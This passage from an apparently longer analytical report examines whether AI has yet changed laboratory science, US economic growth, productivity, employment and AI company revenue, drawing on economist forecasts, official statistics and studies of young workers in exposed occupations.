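AI can sometimes improve experimental methods. R&D World reports that GPT-5, in a project by OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, made molecular cloning, a standard way of copying pieces of DNA, 79 times as efficient. But a biologist who spends 5% of a project on cloning would finish the project at most about 5% faster.

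Better models could help more by improving the choice of experiments. If one in ten of a laboratory's hypotheses is right, ten tests a year produce one discovery. If AI raises that share to one in five, the same ten tests produce two. This is the most serious challenge to the modest-gains view of laboratory science, because it speeds up discovery even if experiments, the bottleneck, take as long as before.

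The evidence for such an improvement comes mostly from single cases. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes how José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, gave the company's Co-Scientist system a problem about antibiotic resistance that his team had already solved but not yet published. Within two days it returned five possible explanations, ranking first the one his team had spent most of a decade working out. Starting with that hypothesis might have saved the team years, but they would still have needed experiments to confirm it.

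Co-Scientist also helped Stanford researchers identify an existing cancer drug as a possible treatment for liver scarring, according to Tech Times' *Gemini for Science Launches With Peer-Reviewed Benchmarks* (2026). The drug reduced one type of damaging change by 91% in lab-grown miniature livers. Clinical trials would be needed to show whether it helps patients. A second Google system, which writes and scores its own programs, produced 14 models that predicted COVID-19 hospital admissions better than the US government's combined forecast. As with hurricanes, a computer could check those predictions against existing records.

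AI companies expect biology to follow mathematics. Dario Amodei said in September 2026 that Anthropic had used Claude to discover a possible successor to the gene-editing method CRISPR, and Isomorphic Labs, a DeepMind spin-out, has 17 potential drugs in development, according to The Economist's *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers*. If AI chooses better candidates, an unusually large share of those drugs should succeed in human trials. The trial results will take years, however much the models improve.

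## Output, jobs and AI revenue so far

Most of AI's possible benefits to laboratory science and medicine still need years of experiments and trials, so they can't have changed national output yet. But Claim C, that the economy, jobs and institutions will absorb AI without disruptive change, is already partly testable. Companies have been building and using AI on a large scale since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and official statistics would show any break in growth or employment.

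### What economists forecast

Economists mostly expect claim C to hold, even if AI becomes very capable. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 69 economists, 27 AI company staff, 25 AI policy specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public for detailed forecasts of the US economy. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. It took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour. Only about 3% of the 4,866 experts invited finished it. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited. Weighting the answers to correct for this made little difference, but weighting can't reveal the views of the roughly 97% of experts who didn't finish.

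Respondents also forecast each outcome under three scenarios, with slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. The scenarios resemble LEAP's. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. On average, economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate 47% and rapid 14%.

They expected output to grow by 2.5% a year until 2030, barely faster than the 2.4% of the previous five years. Most government and private forecasters expected about 2%. For the long run, the groups' median forecasts were as follows, where participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one:

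| Group | Yearly growth, 2045–2049 | The same, if AI progress is rapid | Participation in 2050 | The same, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI company and policy experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Forecasts for moderate AI progress fall between the overall forecasts and those for rapid progress. Even with rapid progress, the median economist expects slower growth than the 4.1% a year that the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973. But an extra percentage point of growth a year would still make the economy about 25% larger in 2050 than it would otherwise be.

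Economists' forecasts for total factor productivity growth, the part of economic growth that doesn't come from more labor or equipment, are just as modest. This growth has recently been about 1% a year, and economists expect it to reach 1.2% by 2030 and 1.5% by 2050. If AI progress is rapid, they expect 2.0% by 2030 and 2.5% by 2050. By comparison, the computer boom of the late 1990s may have added about 0.65 percentage points a year.

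Karger and colleagues estimate that rapid AI progress would remove about 10 million people from the workforce by 2050. Workforce participation was 62% in February 2026. Economists expect it to fall by 2.8 points with slow AI progress, mostly because the population is aging, and by 7 points with rapid progress. The 4.2-point difference is about 11 million of 270 million adults, which the researchers round down to 10 million.

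Whether that would be disruptive depends on how quickly the jobs were lost. Spread evenly over 24 years, 10 million job losses would be about 35,000 a month, in a country where employers lay off or dismiss about 1.6 million people a month. If most of the losses came within three years, they would add almost 280,000 a month to normal layoffs, and many of the people affected would be offering employers the same few skills.

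The median forecasts, including the one for 3.5% growth, also don't show how uncertain the economists were. With rapid progress, the typical economist thought growth in the late 2040s could plausibly be from 1% to 7%. The economists' combined answers implied about a one-in-seven chance that labor force participation would fall below 45%, which would mean tens of millions of people leaving the workforce.

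### Capability or effects

People can disagree about future growth because they expect different progress in AI or because they expect different effects from the same AI. Karger and colleagues used a variance decomposition to split the spread of forecasts into the part explained by different beliefs about AI progress and the part that remains when progress is held fixed. Most of the disagreement about long-run growth was about effects. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that people instead disagree mainly about whether highly capable AI will arrive.

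The economists' answers suggest why beliefs about the chance of rapid progress matter less than beliefs about its effect on growth. The middle half put that chance between 7% and 20%. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, moving from 7% to 20% raises a forecast by only 0.13 points. But two economists who are both certain of rapid progress can easily differ by 3 points, with one expecting growth of 2% and the other 5%.

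Published models disagree in a similar way. The Wharton Budget Model projects that AI will raise output by a total of 1.5% by 2035. The OECD estimates a gain of 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year for a decade in highly exposed countries, or 4 to 14% in total. Acemoglu's estimate is lower than both.

However, the survey probably understates disagreement about capability, because its scenarios describe AI in 2030 while the long-run forecasts are for 2050. Suppose two economists agree on moderate progress by 2030, but one expects AI to surpass people at everything by 2035 and the other expects progress to level off. The decomposition would count their disagreement about capability after 2030 as a disagreement about effects.

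The result still matters for the modest-gains view because many economists would need to see AI's effects before giving up claim C. It would not be enough for AI to exceed their expectations, as it did in mathematics soon after the survey closed.

### The official figures

At first sight, recent growth looks like the beginning of such an effect. US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Economic Analysis, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). Nonfarm business productivity was 2.1% higher that quarter than a year earlier (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). Payrolls were almost unchanged in November, and unemployment held at 4% (IBTimes UK, *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%*).

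| Measure | Latest figure | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth, third quarter of 2026 (annual rate) | 4.3% | 2.2% in the second quarter |
| Growth in output per hour, year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% | about 2% a year since 1947 |
| Unemployment, November 2026 | 4.0% | 4.1% in October |
| Participation, November 2026 | 61.8% | 62.6% in January 2025 |

One quarter of fast growth does not show that the trend has changed. The chart in Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, shows growth of 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2% two quarters later. Growth over the last four quarters averaged about 2.2%, which is ordinary. The government had also first estimated third-quarter growth at 3.4%, before revising it to 4.3%. That 0.9-point revision is larger than most estimates of AI's contribution to growth, so any effect of AI on quarterly growth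 is probably smaller than the usual revisions.

The productivity data are slightly more suggestive. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that output per hour has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. But the faster growth began three years before ChatGPT came out. In the same data release, labor's share of output was 53.0%, the lowest since records began in 1947. Several economists expect AI to lower this share by replacing workers, and real hourly pay rose only half as fast as productivity over the past year. The record low is worth watching, but it doesn't show that AI is the cause.

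Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, after adding an average of 67,000 a month over the previous year. The unemployment rate is low, at 4.0%, partly because the labor force shrank by about a million people in a year. Some of those people may have lost work to AI and given up looking, which would lower the rate. However, the number of people outside the labor force who want a job fell by 547,000 in November. Economists point to retirement and tighter immigration as possible reasons for the smaller labor force. Labor force participation has already fallen about half as much as economists expected it to fall between January 2025 and 2030.

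### Spending on data centers

AI can raise output in two ways that people often confuse. Building data centers adds to output even if nobody uses the AI in them. Workers who use AI may also produce more per hour, and only this is the kind of productivity gain meant in the modest-gains view.

The spending is enormous. The largest data-center builders, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, will roughly double their investment to about $800 billion in 2026, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth*. Yet estimates of how much AI investment added to US growth in 2025 start at zero:

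- "Basically zero", according to Goldman Sachs' chief economist, whom Gizmodo's *AI added basically zero to US economic growth last year* quotes.
- About 0.3 percentage points, according to the consultancy Capital Economics, which expects about the same for 2026.
- About 0.5 points, according to the International Monetary Fund's annual report, as covered in Gulf News' *IMF says AI could transform economic policy* (2026).

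Other estimates are much larger. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that spending on information-processing equipment and software made up 92% of growth in the first half of 2025. James Knightley of the bank ING estimated that technology investment made up about half of growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026.

Imports explain much of the difference. Suppose a company fills a Texas data center with $10 billion of equipment, $8 billion of it from Taiwan. Investment rises by $10 billion, but statisticians subtract the $8 billion of imports, so US output rises by only $2 billion. Knightley's figure leaves out that subtraction. Economists at the Federal Reserve estimated that AI spending contributed about 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1% growth in the first quarter of 2026. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports that the estimate would have been higher without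 imported parts, since net imports of computers and components alone took 0.45 points off growth.

Even a figure that allows for imports doesn't show how large the economy would have been without AI, because the builders, electricians and money would have gone somewhere else. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to compare output with and without AI. In the model, the buildout alone has raised output by about 0.3%. The accompanying rise in share prices, which leads shareholders to spend more, brings the total to about 0.6%. These are total gains, not gains per year, and they are small partly because the economy was already near full employment, so the extra demand pushed up interest rates and held back other investment, such as housing.

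Furman warns that this is only one model. But people usually want to know what AI has changed, and his comparison comes much closer to showing that than the 92% figure does.

The model also implies that the boom has lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points, or roughly half a million people. If AI use had put half a million people out of work, the two effects would have canceled out, leaving the unemployment rate where it is now. A steady unemployment rate is therefore weaker support for claim C than it seems.

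Furman estimates that if data-center construction stopped and AI shares lost their gains, the boom's effects would roughly reverse, and faster than they built up. Capital Economics calculates that the current level of investment would need about $2 trillion a year in AI revenue by the early 2030s, which it considers very unlikely. A crash caused by disappointing AI would still put people out of work, so claim C would fail in that case too.

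### Gains from using AI

Many US workers use AI, but for a small share of their work. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) reports that 37% of US workers used generative AI in August 2025. By the end of that year, AI was assisting with only 5.7% of work. These figures suggest that the average user got help with about 15% of their work. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026, by Carollo, Crane and two other Federal Reserve economists) reports that most firms still used AI lightly or not at all, though adoption was growing rapidly.

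They judged AI's effect on national productivity to be small so far, and thought the recent pickup probably came from causes that predate generative AI. They finished most of the analysis in June 2026, so it doesn't cover the latest models. Furman is a little more positive. He believes a small productivity gain from AI use has begun to appear, but calls the signs debatable.

As a rough estimate, suppose AI saves a quarter of the time on the work it assists with, which makes up 5.7% of hours worked. Of every 100 hours, 5.7 now do what used to take 7.6, so output per hour would be 1.9% higher if workers put all the saved time into producing more. Spread over the three years from ChatGPT's release to the end of 2025, that is about 0.6 percentage points a year, close to the boost from computers in the late 1990s.

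A gain of that size would probably be noticeable before long. Either AI saves less time than people think, as in METR's first trial with programmers, or bottlenecks prevent much of the saved time from increasing output, as seems to happen at software companies.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The strongest evidence of harm to jobs concerns people at the start of their careers. Karger and colleagues describe four studies from 2025 and 2026 that reach different conclusions:

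| Study | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) | US workers aged 22 to 25 in more and less exposed occupations | Employment fell 13% in the most exposed occupations relative to others |
| Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) | Danish employers that did and didn't adopt AI | A similar decline among young workers, but unrelated to whether their employer adopted AI |
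| Gimbel and colleagues (2025) | The mix of occupations across the workforce | Broadly stable |
| Davis (2026) | US sectors with high exposure and the rest of the economy | Employment has lagged since late 2022, but wages haven't fallen |

The studies conflict less than their headlines do, because they measure different things. Gimbel and colleagues looked at all workers, and a large loss in a small group barely changes the total. Suppose 1.5 million young people work in the most exposed occupations. A 13% loss would be 195,000 jobs, or about 0.1% of US employment. The occupational mix would look stable even if AI caused all of those losses.

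A relative decline compares employment in exposed occupations with employment elsewhere. If employment of young people fell by 6% in exposed occupations and rose by 8% elsewhere, the relative decline would be 13% (0.94 divided by 1.08 is 0.87). That doesn't mean 13% of young workers were dismissed, and most of such a decline can come from employers hiring fewer beginners.

The main disagreement is about the cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted workers by exposure, the share of an occupation's work that AI could in principle do. Anything else that hit the same occupations after 2022 would produce the same pattern. For example, if software companies had hired too many people during the pandemic and then stopped hiring, fewer young programmers would have found work even without AI.

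Humlum and Vestergaard checked this by comparing employers. If AI was replacing beginners, firms that adopted it should have cut back on beginners more than firms that didn't, but they hadn't. This is a more direct test of AI's role, but it could still miss a real effect. A company that hasn't adopted AI may stop hiring juniors because it expects to adopt it soon, or may lose customers to a competitor that has. Growing firms may also adopt new tools sooner, and their growth would hide any jobs that AI replaced. Denmark may also differ from the United States.

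Wage data are inconclusive about whether AI has reduced demand for workers. Falling demand normally pushes pay down, yet in American occupations exposed to AI, pay rose as young people's employment fell. Employers may want fewer but more experienced people. Average pay can also rise simply because there are fewer low-paid workers. In a team of two seniors earning $150,000 and two juniors earning $90,000, the average is $120,000. If one junior leaves and isn't replaced, the average rises to $130,000 without anyone getting a raise.

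Researchers found in two countries that fewer young people are getting work in exposed occupations, so the decline is well supported. It is plausible but unproven that AI is the main reason. The Federal Reserve economists also described the labor-market effects as small and somewhat mixed. All of this evidence is from before agents could do several hours of work alone, and the agents of late 2026 are much closer to doing a beginner's job than the chatbots of 2023 were.

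Economists in the Karger survey expected the share of business and analytical jobs to grow from 20.4% of the labor force in 2025 to 21% in 2030 and 22% in 2050. If AI progressed rapidly, they expected the share to stay near 20% in 2050, while superforecasters expected 16%. The economists' predictions about which occupations would grow were unrelated to a standard measure of AI exposure. Either the economists think exposure is a poor predictor of job losses, or they gave it too little thought.

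### AI company revenue

Forecasters have been much too low on revenue, even those who expected the most from AI:

| Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey: OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI 2027: largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion (Anthropic) |

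All these figures are annualized, which usually means the latest month's revenue times twelve. Todd, who reported the last two results, is a rare exception to the pattern. His median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

Epoch AI examined why forecasters in the AI Digest survey underestimated revenue. The survey gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, the total was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold in a year. Tripling the correct starting figure would still have given only $19.2 billion, so the outdated figure explains only a small part of the error.

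AI revenue is strong evidence that customers find AI useful, or at least expect to. Companies rarely keep paying for a tool they don't use, whereas a model can score well on a benchmark for skills nobody needs. Comparing the amounts resolves the apparent contradiction between this revenue and the growth statistics.

US output is more than $30 trillion a year. The AI Digest forecasters' error of $14.4 billion was almost half of the actual revenue, but it is about 0.05% of US output. Even $100 billion is about 0.3%, and some of that revenue comes from customers abroad. Annualized revenue also overstates what a fast-growing company has earned so far. If it grew at a steady rate from $30 billion to $100 billion over seven months, the company would have earned about $34 billion in those months.

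Most sales to businesses don't count directly toward output, because statisticians subtract what a company buys from other companies to avoid counting it twice. If a law firm spends $1 million on AI and charges its clients the same as before for the same work, the AI company adds $1 million to output and the law firm adds $1 million less than before, so the total doesn't change. Total output rises only when the firm handles more cases or the staff it no longer needs produce something elsewhere, which can take years.

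In the meantime, adopting AI can make productivity look worse. Suppose a company with 100 employees has five of them spend a year rebuilding its databases and procedures for AI. This is an investment, like buying a machine, but statisticians generally count the employees' time as an ordinary cost. The company therefore appears to produce 5% less per hour that year, and the benefits come later. Other benefits never appear in the statistics. Someone who gets free tax advice from a chatbot instead of paying an accountant is better off, but measured output falls.

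These explanations work only while AI is small. At the $2 trillion that Capital Economics mentions, AI revenue would equal about 6% of today's output, and an industry of that size would change the statistics. To get there from $100 billion in July 2026, revenue would have to grow by about 65% a year for six years. That is far slower than its recent growth, so "very unlikely" seems too confident, although few companies keep growing that fast once they are large.

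### Missing or only delayed

In November 2026 the political writer Richard Hanania argued that people should separate the prediction that AI would improve very fast from the prediction that it would transform the world. He wrote that the first was clearly right, but that this makes the absence of disruptive change more puzzling, because if AI is so capable, growth and job losses should be visible by now.

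Hanania is right that correctly forecasting AI benchmark scores doesn't make people's employment forecasts trustworthy, since they have no comparable record on employment. His argument is also a problem for anyone who expected AI's abilities alone to bring disruption, because AI now proves famous theorems while the economy grows at about its usual rate.

The usual reply is that the change is delayed. Economists in the Karger survey who expected modest growth most often attributed it to slow and uneven adoption. They cited electricity, cars and personal computers, which all took decades to raise productivity. Most firms use AI only lightly, which is consistent with a delay. Hanania's case would be much stronger if companies were already using AI for most of their work and productivity still hadn't risen.

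The missing effects are weak evidence either way. Suppose, as an invented example, that someone thinks today's kind of AI is as likely as not to transform the economy within 20 years. The chance of seeing no clear effect in the first four years might be 85% if the transformation is coming and 100% if it isn't. Four years without a clear effect would then lower the probability of transformation only from 50% to about 46%. Ten such years should lower it much further, so delay becomes a less plausible explanation the longer the effects are missing.

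The four years since 2022 are long enough to fairly judge chatbots that draft emails, but agents that complete long tasks became common only in the past year or so, and the latest output figures end in September 2026. Hanania's question is therefore a better objection to the claims people made about ChatGPT in 2023 than to current claims about agents.

Disruption in a small profession doesn't show up in national statistics. Hanania's puzzle applies to the economy as a whole, but AI is already disrupting mathematics.
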